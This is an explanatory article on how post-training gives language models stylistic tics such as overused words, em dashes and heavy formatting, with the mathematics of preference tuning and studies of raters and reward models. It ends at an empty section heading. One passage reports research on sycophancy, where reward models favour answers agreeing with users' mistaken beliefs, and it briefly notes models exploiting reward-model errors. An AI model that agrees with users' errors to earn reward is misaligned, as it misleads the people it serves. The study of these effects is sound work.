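# Stylistic Tics Left by Post-Training as Fingerprints of Language Models

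## How chatbots are trained and what counts as a stylistic tic

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini habitually repeat the same words and sentence patterns, and they use bold type and bullet points where a person might write a plain paragraph. Observers noticed these habits soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Juzek and Ward (2025) describe in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* how words like "delve" suddenly became much more common in scientific English. The habits differ from one model to another, and people have begun to treat them as evidence that a machine wrote a student's essay, for example, or that one company trained its model on the output of another company's model. The strength of this evidence depends partly on where the habits come from. Much of the research points to post-training, which is all the training a model receives after it has learned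 to predict text.

### From base model to chatbot

A chatbot is a large language model, a program that writes by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Its developers first train it only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Given the first half of a research abstract, a base model will write a plausible second half. It has no strong tendency to answer questions or carry out requests until developers add one in post-training.

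Most companies keep the details of training private, but a few groups publish nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, including the training data for each stage. The team trained the base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from web pages and scientific papers. Towards the end of base training, they added instructions with answers and step-by-step reasoning to prepare the models for post-training. So even a base model may carry traces of chatbot-like text.

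The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts, pair each with an example answer, and train the model to imitate the answers. The model is still learning to predict the next token, but on different text. Whoever writes the examples decides what a good answer looks like, and the writer is often another model. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its smaller version was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million examples. Two other models wrote most of the answers: QwQ-32B for mathematics, code and precise instructions, and DeepSeek R1 for ordinary chat. The team removed answers that failed correctness tests, repeated themselves too much or mentioned other developers. Filters like these leave most of the style in place. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that models tuned on different chatbots'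 answers kept the traits of the chatbot they had learned from.

Preference tuning trains a chatbot on comparisons between answers instead of examples to copy. In the older version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid raters see two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks. Then the chatbot produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The raters' taste therefore affects the chatbot indirectly, through the reward model's estimate of what they would pick. Juzek and Ward note that companies often recruit these raters in the Global South, and that the major firms do not disclose how they run the process.

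Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot without the reward model, directly on pairs of answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). People don't have to compare the answers. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues used 200,000 prompts. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) wrote the chosen answers, and a much weaker Qwen model with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones. The team wanted the answers to differ in reasoning, but the pairs would also contain any consistent difference in style between the two models. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for everyday chat, the team added pairs that a language model had judged.

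Finally, developers use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A program compares the result of a sum with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns a reward. No rater or reward model takes part, and the reward does not depend on how well the answer is written, though style can still drift as a side effect. Ordinary conversation has no known solution to check against. Ettinger and colleagues included general chat among their roughly 100,000 prompts for this stage, and used another language model to judge tasks that no program could check. Developers can also reward particular traits, as OpenAI did when it trained a "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that this training led to models that kept mentioning goblins.

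The order of these stages varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models through their training. OLMo 2 went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before DPO and a further alignment stage at the end. One line of Olmo 3 skipped SFT. A difference between a base model and the finished chatbot shows that post-training as a whole changed something, but researchers need the versions in between to tell which stage did it. Outsiders often lack even the base model for the best-known chatbots. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, left ChatGPT out of their comparison partly because OpenAI has released no base version of its models since GPT-4.

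### Kinds of tic

A stylistic tic is a word, phrase, sentence pattern, punctuation mark, emoji or formatting habit that a model uses far more, or far less, than a stated comparison group. In *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic more narrowly, as a recurrent pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need", because frequency alone can mislead. A manual has to repeat its technical terms, for example, and a word of reassurance may be right for someone who has just described a bad week. This condition is sensible but hard to measure, so most measurements rely on comparing texts written for the same purpose.

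The most familiar tics are single words. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-4o used "camaraderie" more than 100 times as often as people did. Stock phrases are easiest to see in fiction. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared 67 models with human writing and found that variants of "voice barely above a whisper" ranked among the most overused phrases of 46 of them. One Mistral model produced "eyes never leaving" 102 times in response to 96 prompts. Other tics are sentence patterns in which the words change but the structure stays the same. *Antislop* also found that constructions of the form "It's not X, it's Y" were 6.3 times as common in some models as in human writing.

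The em dash is a famous punctuation tic. A guide by volunteer Wikipedia editors, which FlowingData quotes, says chatbots use it more than nonprofessional writers in the same genre do, often where a person would put a comma or a colon. The rate has changed between model releases. The guide also covers emoji, as Lit Hub's *Here's a handy guide to help you spot AI writing* points out. For example, in a post called *Signs of AI writing* on a forum for users of the painting program Krita, a moderator recalls a wave of spam with emoji for bullet points, though this is an impression rather than a measurement.

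Formatting habits mostly involve markdown, a way of formatting plain text with ordinary characters. Two asterisks on each side of a word make it bold, a hash sign at the start of a line makes a heading, and a hyphen or a number starts a list item. Chat windows display these marks as formatting. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to bold the key point of each numbered item and add headings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to simple lists. Underusing words can also be a tic. In the same study, Claude wrote "the", "and", "to" and "of" less often than the four other chatbots.

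### The overuse ratio

To say how strong a tic is, researchers divide one frequency by another. Paech and colleagues define the ratio for a pattern *p* as its frequency in the model's text over its frequency in human text, and the same division works with any other comparison group:

overuse ratio(*p*) = rate of *p* in the model's text ÷ rate of *p* in the comparison text

The rates matter because the two bodies of text are rarely the same length. Suppose a chatbot's answers total 2 million words and contain "underscore" 250 times, while the comparison text totals 3 million words and contains it 12 times. The chatbot's rate is 125 per million words and the comparison rate is 4 per million, so the overuse ratio is 125 ÷ 4, or about 31. Dividing the raw counts would have given about 21.

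Those are round numbers for illustration, but they are close to real ones. Juzek and Ward had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue the same scientific abstracts. The post-trained version used the verb "underscore" 124.9 times per million words and the base version 4.3 times, a ratio of 29. (They print it as an increase of 2,829%. An increase of 100% is a ratio of 2, so the two figures agree.)

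Very large ratios deserve suspicion. In the same comparison, "radar" was 27 times as common after post-training, because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only the post-trained model kept using the word. The base model used it 0.6 times per million words, which means one or two occurrences in a corpus of around two million words. One more occurrence would have cut the ratio by a third or more. The highest ratio in Paech and colleagues' data, 85,513 for the name "Elara" in stories by Google's Gemma 3, is also so large largely because the name is rare in other writing. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) sets a minimum value for the denominator to address this problem, and reports the difference between the two frequencies alongside the ratio.

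*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) divides the share of abstracts that contain a word at least once by the share expected from the trend of earlier years. This ratio measures how scientific writing changed, regardless of who or what wrote it, so it is not interchangeable with a ratio of model text to human text.

### Compared with whom?

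A word's overuse ratio depends on the baseline used for comparison. Juzek and colleagues give a made-up example in which a word occurs in 10% of human passages, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the post-trained model's. The post-trained model's ratio is 2 relative to people but only 1.7 relative to the base model, because the base model already used the word more than people did.

Their measurements on six model families show how much the two comparisons can differ. They had each model continue scientific abstracts, took passages of 50 words, and checked which words appeared in them. Forms of "suggest" appeared in more of the post-trained models' passages than of the human ones, by 9.3 percentage points on average. That is clear overuse compared with human writing, but the base models exceeded people by 9.6 points, so post-training added nothing on average. For "these", most of the excess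 appeared after post-training, with the base models 2.2 points above people and the post-trained models 16.2 points above. Attributing a tic to post-training therefore requires a comparison with the base model.

What counts as a tic also depends on whose writing the models are compared with. Paech and colleagues compared the models' phrases with stories from Reddit and out-of-copyright books, and they caution that a list of tics from fiction will not fit professional prose. *The Economist*, in a study that Gruber (2026) quotes, asked four chatbots to write versions of its own articles and compared them with the originals. This keeps the subject matter constant, but a habit that the magazine's editors remove from its articles would look like a machine's tic even if most people shared it. The Wikipedia guide compares chatbots' use of em dashes with that of amateurs, while acknowledging that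 novelists have always used more em dashes than the typical layperson.

Comparing chatbots with one another gives a different list again. "Flickered" was among the most overused words of 66 of the 67 models in Paech and colleagues' study, so it distinguishes models from people but hardly helps to tell models apart. Sun and colleagues compared only chatbots and found much plainer expressions. "Certainly" and "overall" pointed to ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" to Claude. Few readers would take any of these everyday expressions for a sign of a machine.

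### Four questions that need different evidence

People use stylistic evidence to settle at least four kinds of question, and often run them together.

Detection means deciding whether a person or a model wrote a text. It requires features that are common in model output and rare in the writing of people who might plausibly have written the text. Habits that all chatbots share are useful here, but a few marker words are weak evidence about a single document. Wu and colleagues conclude from studies of academic writing that such words can be used to track a trend across many papers but not to determine who wrote any one of them. The author may have had a chatbot draft the text or only tidy the grammar, or may just have picked up a fashionable word.

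Attribution means deciding which model wrote a text. Habits that the candidate models share are little help, so the evidence has to come from differences between them. A fingerprint is a set of unplanned features that together distinguish one model's output from that of others. A watermark is a hidden pattern that the developer deliberately builds into the text as the model generates it, so that someone with the right test can find it later.

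Fabrication detection means showing that a text is not what its presenter says it is, for instance that a supposed witness's account came from a chatbot. Style can at most show that a model produced the wording. A real witness might have dictated a true story and asked a chatbot to clean it up, and a person can write a false account without a chatbot. Anyone who alleges fabrication has to establish how the text was presented, what the supposed author contributed, and why assisted editing does not explain the stylistic match to a model.

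A provenance claim is about the origin of a model rather than a text. The claim may be that developers trained the model on another model's outputs, which is called distillation, or that the model is another one under a new name. Similar style is evidence for such a claim but not proof, because two models can resemble each other through a common source. For example, the answers that QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote for training Olmo 3 are public. Another developer could train a model on them that writes much like Olmo 3, although neither model had learned from the other.

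## Why training on preferences can turn a slight liking into a habit

Preference tuning can turn a feature that raters barely favor into a strong tic. In an experiment by Juzek and Ward, people who compared two versions of an abstract chose the one with more chatbot-associated words only 52.4% of the time. Yet chatbots use some of these words many times as often as their base models do. The mathematics of preference tuning shows how such a small preference could grow.

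### From choices to rewards

A reward model gives each answer a score, but raters only supply choices. To connect the two, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(reward of A) ÷ [exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B)]

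where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Rearranging this turns a share of choices into a difference in reward:

reward of A − reward of B = ln(share choosing A ÷ share choosing B)

where ln is the natural logarithm. An even split gives a difference of zero, and a 75% preference gives about 1.10. The 52.4% preference gives ln(0.524 ÷ 0.476), or about 0.096.

An overall percentage can mislead when preferences vary from pair to pair. Suppose answers with a certain feature win 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth, where the feature ruins the answer. They win 54% of all votes, but their average reward difference, calculated as the logarithm of the odds of winning each pair, is about −0.09 because the large negative value in the tenth pair outweighs the small positive values in the other nine. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How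 RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that if the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the average of these logarithms determines which kind of answer gets the higher average reward.

### Reward with a penalty for drifting

Developers next train the chatbot to give answers with high rewards. If they did only this, even a tiny majority of raters would decide which answer the chatbot gives. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two answers that raters prefer 51% to 49%. The first has a slightly higher reward, so a model that maximizes reward alone will always give it.

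Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. Training then tries to maximize

average reward − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(new probability ÷ old probability) over the answers the new model gives. The number β (beta) sets how strongly training penalizes drift, so a small β allows large changes.

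The best possible solution has a simple form. At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that reward − β × ln(new probability ÷ old probability) must have the same value for every answer, which leads to

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short formal proof. The result is much older than chatbots: physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that researchers on language models largely rediscovered it. It also applies to DPO. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced the method, rearranged the formula so that the chatbot's own probabilities take the place of the reward.

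For tics, the useful quantity is the odds of a feature, meaning the share of answers that have it divided by the share that don't. Suppose that having the feature adds a fixed amount to an answer's reward, and that answers with and without it are otherwise alike. Dividing the formula for one group by the formula for the other gives

new odds = old odds × exp(reward difference ÷ β)

### A worked example

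If a feature appears in 1% of the starting model's answers and raters choose the answer with it 52.4% of the time, training with β at 0.05 multiplies the odds of the feature appearing by exp(0.096 ÷ 0.05), or about 6.8. The feature then appears in about 6.5% of answers. With β at 0.1, the factor is only about 2.6, because halving β squares the factor and doubling β takes its square root. The last column of the table shows the result if raters dislike the feature just as slightly.

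| β | Odds multiplied or divided by | Share of answers if raters choose the feature 52.4% of the time | Share if they choose it 47.6% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 6.5% | 0.15% |
| 0.01 | about 15,000 | 99.3% | 0.00007% |

These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate any real model. The 52.4% comes from abstracts loaded with many chatbot-associated words, so it can't be the preference for any single word. The value of β also means little by itself, because the formula uses only the reward divided by β. A developer who doubles every reward has to double β to get the same model.

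Slight dislikes may also leave fingerprints, and are one possible reason for Llama's lack of em dashes. Absences are harder to use as evidence in a short text, though, because a person may also write a few paragraphs without an em dash.

One result from Juzek and Ward fits the theory badly. Participants chose the version with more chatbot-associated words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". If Meta's training had rewarded the same preference, the post-trained Llama should have used "nuanced" less than the base model, but it used the word more than 80 times as often. Perhaps Meta's preference data favored the word, or the increase came from another stage of training.

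### Features that ride along

Answers with and without a feature are rarely alike in other respects. An answer with headings is probably also longer and more thorough. Shapira and colleagues derive an exact result for any yes-or-no feature without assuming that the answers are otherwise alike. It implies that the odds of the feature are multiplied by the average of exp(reward ÷ β) among answers with the feature, divided by the same average among answers without it. So even if raters have no opinion about headings, headings will spread if they tend to accompany thoroughness that raters like. When β is small, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others in their group's average.

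The same result shows that preference tuning can't introduce a habit the starting model lacks. If that model never produces a feature, the feature's odds are zero, and multiplying them changes nothing. Tuning can make a rare habit common, but the habit must first come from web text or from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning.

Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction of change on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt they collected 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The team then had a model write several new answers to each prompt and kept only the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on prompts where agreement had scored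 higher, and rarer where correction had. The reward difference did predict the direction of the change, although the experiment studied sycophancy rather than a stylistic tic, and selected answers rather than training a model.

### Different raters, different tics

If small preferences grow this much, small differences between groups of raters should grow too. Suppose two laboratories start from the same model and set β at 0.05, but one laboratory's raters choose a certain feature 52.4% of the time and the other's choose it 47.6% of the time. The first chatbot will use the feature in 6.5% of its answers and the second in 0.15%, so a difference of less than five percentage points between raters becomes a more than 40-fold difference between chatbots. Differences in rating instructions or working conditions can have the same effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats shifts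 in the raters' own state as another bias that a reward model can learn and training can amplify.

Laboratories that share raters or judges should produce models with more similar tics, because the models will be rewarded for the same things. Laboratories often share AI judges. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, and a GPT model judged some of the pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct. Any stylistic bias in the judge can then pass to every model trained on its choices.

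But a shared judge doesn't erase the differences models start with. If one model starts with a feature in 1% of answers and another in 2%, the same rewards at a β of 0.05 raise them to 6.5% and 12.2%, so the second still uses it about twice as often. The two become nearly indistinguishable only under a much stronger push, such as a β of 0.01, where both would use the feature in more than 99% of answers. Training one model on another's outputs can also make their styles more similar.

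### Typicality bias

Some preferences may be common to almost all raters. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people systematically favor familiar-sounding text, a tendency it calls typicality bias. The idea draws on findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

The team measured familiarity by the probability that a base model assigns to a text, since such models give typical text a higher probability. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset that rates correctness and helpfulness separately. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and its odds of doing so rose by a factor of 1.42 to 1.47 for each standard deviation of difference in typicality, depending on which of two base models was used.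 The effect also held in a set of 28,283 pairs after the team adjusted for correctness.

In a second test, the team checked whether five base models gave a higher probability to the preferred answers in four preference datasets. The models did so 51.6% to 61.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An AI judge rated the answers in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so replacing human raters with AI does not remove the effect. This test is weaker evidence because the team didn't match the answers for quality, and good answers may simply be more predictable.

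Typicality bias matters most when several answers are equally good. Under the basic formula, training leaves the balance between such answers alone, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. If the starting model tells one joke 60% of the time and an equally good one 40% of the time, the trained model will do the same. *Verbalized Sampling* adds a bonus to the reward, equal to a weight α (alpha) times the logarithm of the answer's old probability. The optimum then becomes

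new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality ÷ β)

An exponent above 1 exaggerates whatever the starting model already favored. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and the 60–40 split between the jokes becomes 69–31. At an exponent of 5, it becomes 88–12. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, the model gives nearly the same answer every time. Collecting more preferences won't solve the problem. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias, because the raters really do have it.

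The size of the effect is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65, but they used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, an estimate of 0.57 per token corresponds to an α of 0.0057. With β at 0.05, this lowers the exponent from 12.4 to about 1.1. An exponent of 1.1 can still matter over a long text, but the effect is much weaker than the published estimates might suggest.

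Typicality bias also explains some tics better than others. It could explain why a chatbot repeats the same stock opening or joke, and why models trained on similar web text settle on similar ones. It does not readily explain the rise of "underscore", which Llama's base model seldom used. A general preference for familiar text should work against a rare word, so raters would have to like the word itself or something that tends to appear with it.

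### How far real training departs from the formula

The formula describes an optimum that real training may not reach. Developers stop early, partly to keep the chatbot from exploiting errors in the reward model. Xiao and colleagues point out that early stopping reduces the distortion without removing it, since training still moves towards the same optimum. A model may also be unable to represent the ideal mixture of answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in that case, a small β can drive the model towards a handful of answers that reliably earn the reward.

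Reward models also learn imperfectly, and their errors can be larger than the raters' actual preferences. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) added 0.7% list-favoring data to a reward model's training set, and the model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%.

Other stages of training also affect how varied a model's answers are, and the answers may become much less varied before preference tuning begins. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt differed in meaning at each stage of Olmo 3. The Think version lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning and another 4% in DPO. The Instruct version, trained with the same sequence of methods but different data, lost 38% and then 23%. (Its fine-tuning began from the fine-tuned Think model, so the two are not fully independent.)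 The final stage, reinforcement learning, had no drift penalty, so there was no β to put into the formula. Diversity rose by 4% in Think and fell by 5% in Instruct. These figures measure diversity of meaning, which is not the same as style.

### Predictions that experiments can test

If preferences cause a tic, raters should favor answers with the tic over answers without it that match in content, length and quality. A reward model trained on their choices should score an answer higher when the tic is added and nothing else changes. Training a model on the same preferences with the labels reversed should make the tic rarer.

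The theory also predicts that the tic will grow during preference training, and will grow more when developers train the same starting model with a smaller β. Near the optimum, halving β should roughly double the change in the tic's log-odds. If the tic is already at full strength after supervised fine-tuning, the example answers used in that stage are a better explanation.

Finally, researchers could train copies of one starting model, each on choices from a different group of raters. The copies should develop different tics. Researchers could also train different starting models on choices from a single group. Those models should change in the same direction while keeping some of their original differences.

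## Experiments on raters and reward signals

Researchers have tested whether raters and reward models favor tics by asking people to choose between similar texts and by giving reward models answers that differ in a single feature. OpenAI has also traced one habit of its chatbots to a particular reward.

### Early work on "delve"

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, first identified overused words systematically instead of relying on anecdotes. They searched 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for words that became much more common between 2020 and 2024. They discarded words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", and stopped once they had 50 words with no such explanation. Then they had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize about 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were also more common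 in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals. In PubMed, "delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words, and "underscores" from 4.5 to 45.2.

ChatGPT used the 21 words far more often than they appear in the likely training sources that Juzek and Ward checked, including news, Wikipedia and preprint abstracts. This suggests that ChatGPT is not simply repeating its training text. Juzek and Ward could not check that text directly because OpenAI does not publish it.

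Another popular explanation is that "delve" comes from the English of the people who rate chatbots' answers, with Nigerian English as the usual example. The pair looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which has samples of many national varieties, and found no variety that particularly favored them. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because most of the samples contain only about a million words, and PubMed authors used "delve" 0.58 times per million words in 2020. Even if a variety used it five times as often, its sample would contain only about three examples. Raters might also like a formal word they seldom use themselves.

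The pair also compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2, the base model and the post-trained Chat version. They measured how predictable the abstracts were to each version, using the average entropy per word (lower means more predictable). The base model scored 1.616 on the human abstracts and 1.633 on ChatGPT's, so the human ones were slightly more predictable. Llama 2 Chat scored 1.051 on the human abstracts and 0.886 on ChatGPT's. Something in Meta's post-training had therefore made ChatGPT's abstracts more predictable to Llama than the human ones, even though a different company built ChatGPT. But the scores cover whole abstracts, so the 21 words may have contributed little to the difference. Llama 2 Chat had also gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

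Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between two ChatGPT versions of the same abstract, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. Across 607 usable ratings, participants slightly favored the versions without the words, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.174). In the half of the pairs where one version had a form of "delve" in its first sentence, participants chose the version without the words about 58% of the time. In the other half, they chose the version *with* the words about 52% of the time, which could also have been chance.

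The researchers suspect that some participants had grown wary of "delve" because they associated it with AI. They also think that forcing ChatGPT to use particular words made some abstracts worse. An abstract that must include "surpasses", for example, has to describe one thing surpassing another. Any study of this kind also has a timing problem, because participants in 2024 could have read about the words ChatGPT overuses. The raters who helped train the first version in 2022 could not have, so they may have reacted to "delve" quite differently.

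### A larger experiment

The 2025 study by Juzek and Ward addressed several of these problems. To find suitable words, they used their comparison of Llama 3.2's base and post-trained versions, Base and Instruct, in which each model continued 9,853 PubMed abstracts from the halfway point. The adjective "nuanced" rose the most, by 8,342%, from 0.6 uses per million words in Base's text to 51.4 in Instruct's. As with "radar", Base's rate rests on one or two uses, so the exact percentage means little, but Instruct used "nuanced" around a hundred times, far too many to be an accident. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and 813 of them were also significantly more frequent in its text than in the human-written second halves.

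The researchers then made texts for people to compare. GPT-4o reduced 50 abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 new versions of each abstract from them. The researchers discarded versions shorter than 90 words or longer than 110, and any that contained one of the 21 words from the earlier study, including "delve". They scored the rest by how many Instruct-favored words they contained, giving more weight to words with larger increases. For 30 of the abstracts, they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one, which gave them texts that differed in their use of these words without anyone having to force the words in.

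Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to resemble the workers companies often hire as raters. Each person saw 20 of the pairs. In the 4,039 ratings Juzek and Ward kept, participants chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 participants, or nearly 47%. Most had failed attention checks hidden in the text, and others had answered too fast or completed too few items. Such rates are common in online studies, and the exclusion rules did not depend on which version a person chose, so there is no obvious reason to think they produced the result. But the exclusions may have made the remaining participants less like real raters. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who skim may treat certain words as a sign of quality. If so, excluding the people who skimmed most would make the preference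 look weaker than it is in practice.

The small size of the effect is a bigger concern. The main statistical test gives p < 0.01, but it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though 213 people rated the same 30 pairs. The researchers also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gave the same estimate of 52.4%, but they tested that estimate against zero instead of 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 55.5%. That range includes an even split. People probably did prefer the wordier versions of these abstracts, but the experiment can't show with confidence that they would do so for other abstracts. Without the pairs that contained "nuanced", the preference rises to 54.5%, but the researchers had not planned to analyze those pairs separately.

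Comparing Base with Instruct doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because Instruct also went through supervised fine-tuning, tool-use training and safety training. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these is known to cause the overuse of words. But Sun and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on a chatbot's answers keep that chatbot's traits, so the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning are also a plausible source. The study's participants weren't the raters whose preferences trained Llama. The study shows that Llama's post-training increased certain words and suggests that people similar to Meta's raters may slightly prefer them, but it doesn't show that the preference caused the increase.

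### Bold type, lists and emoji

Formatting is easier to study than vocabulary, because a researcher can remove the bold type from an answer and leave every word in place. *From Lists to Emojis*, the 2024 work on reward models that learned to favor lists, began with nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The answers voters preferred had more bold type, lists and exclamation marks than those they rejected. GPT-4, acting as a judge in another dataset, favored the same features more strongly. It also favored emoji and links, which the human voters did not.

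Preferred answers may have more lists because they are longer or more thorough. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared only pairs in which one answer had a given feature and the other did not. In a sample of 2,500 pairs used to train reward models, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time, though the paired answers could still differ in quality. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* also identified formatting, using a method that looks for patterns without choosing them in advance. It found that five to ten concepts account for much of what raters favor in six widely used datasets, and gives multi-paragraph answers with headers as an example.

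To isolate the effect of formatting, *From Lists to Emojis* used 200 pairs of answers for each feature. The answers in each pair were identical except that only one had the feature, so an unbiased judge should choose each about half the time. The table shows how often four AI judges favored the answer with the feature, with ties counted as half.

| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Exclamation marks |
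|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% |

All four judges strongly favored bold type, which may help explain why it is so common across chatbots. They differed sharply on emoji. Skywork-Critic favored the answer with emoji 97% of the time, and FsfairX only 15%. A chatbot trained with Skywork-Critic would probably use emoji more often than one trained with FsfairX.

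The same work tested how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. The team removed every answer with the feature in question from a set of preference data, trained a reward model on the rest, and then added a few pairs in which the formatted answer always won. Adding 0.7% produced the jump from 51% to 77.5% for lists, but even 0.14% was enough to reach 71.5%. For bold type, 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%. (The 57.5% is itself a surprise, since the training data contained no bold type at all.)

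The two answers in each added pair differed only in formatting, so a reward model would need more examples of ordinary data to learn the same preference. The percentages also measure how often the formatted answer scores higher, not by how much, so a reward model that favors lists 77.5% of the time could still have only a small effect on a chatbot.

In this case, the chatbot did become biased too. *From Lists to Emojis* used the reward models to choose the best and worst of several answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct, then trained Llama on those choices with DPO. Llama already used a lot of bold type and lists, and it used more after training with any of the reward models, including the one without added bias. Its use of bold increased most with the reward model that had extra examples of bold type.

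Online training, in which the chatbot keeps writing new answers and the reward model keeps scoring them, amplified the habits further. It gives the chatbot more chances to find whatever scores well. One round of online DPO on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and later rounds added more. Part of the reason may be that after each round the team began measuring drift from the newly trained model, so the drift penalty never applied to the total change. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, also produced more formatting than ordinary DPO, but its penalty setting started at 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO.

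### Reward models can exaggerate people's tastes

A chatbot can also pick up habits that people do not want if the reward model misjudges what people like. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for such errors by having GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as lists, jargon or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the team compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models.

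For lists, the reward models' scores conflicted with the majority's choice only about 15% of the time, so chatbots may use lists so much partly because people like them. For jargon and vagueness, the scores conflicted with people's choices more than half the time, usually because the exaggerated version scored higher. Averaged over the five features tested, the amount of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a reward model. The training data favored jargon only slightly, at 54.4%, which is close to the preference Juzek and Ward found for chatbot words, but the reward models amplified this into a strong preference that the human judges did not share. Overused words could arise in the same way, although the study did not test individual words.

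Reward models may respond to the styles of particular chatbots. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured how probable each of 4,800 answers was according to one chatbot, compared with the median of nine others, and checked whether answers typical of that chatbot got higher or lower rewards. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each of the five reward models had some between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative, for individual chatbots. Some of this could reflect quality, since a good chatbot's typical answers may deserve higher scores. But if it is partly style, training with a reward model could move a new chatbot towards an older one's habits, even if the new one never trained on the older one's answers.

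### Attempts to remove the bias

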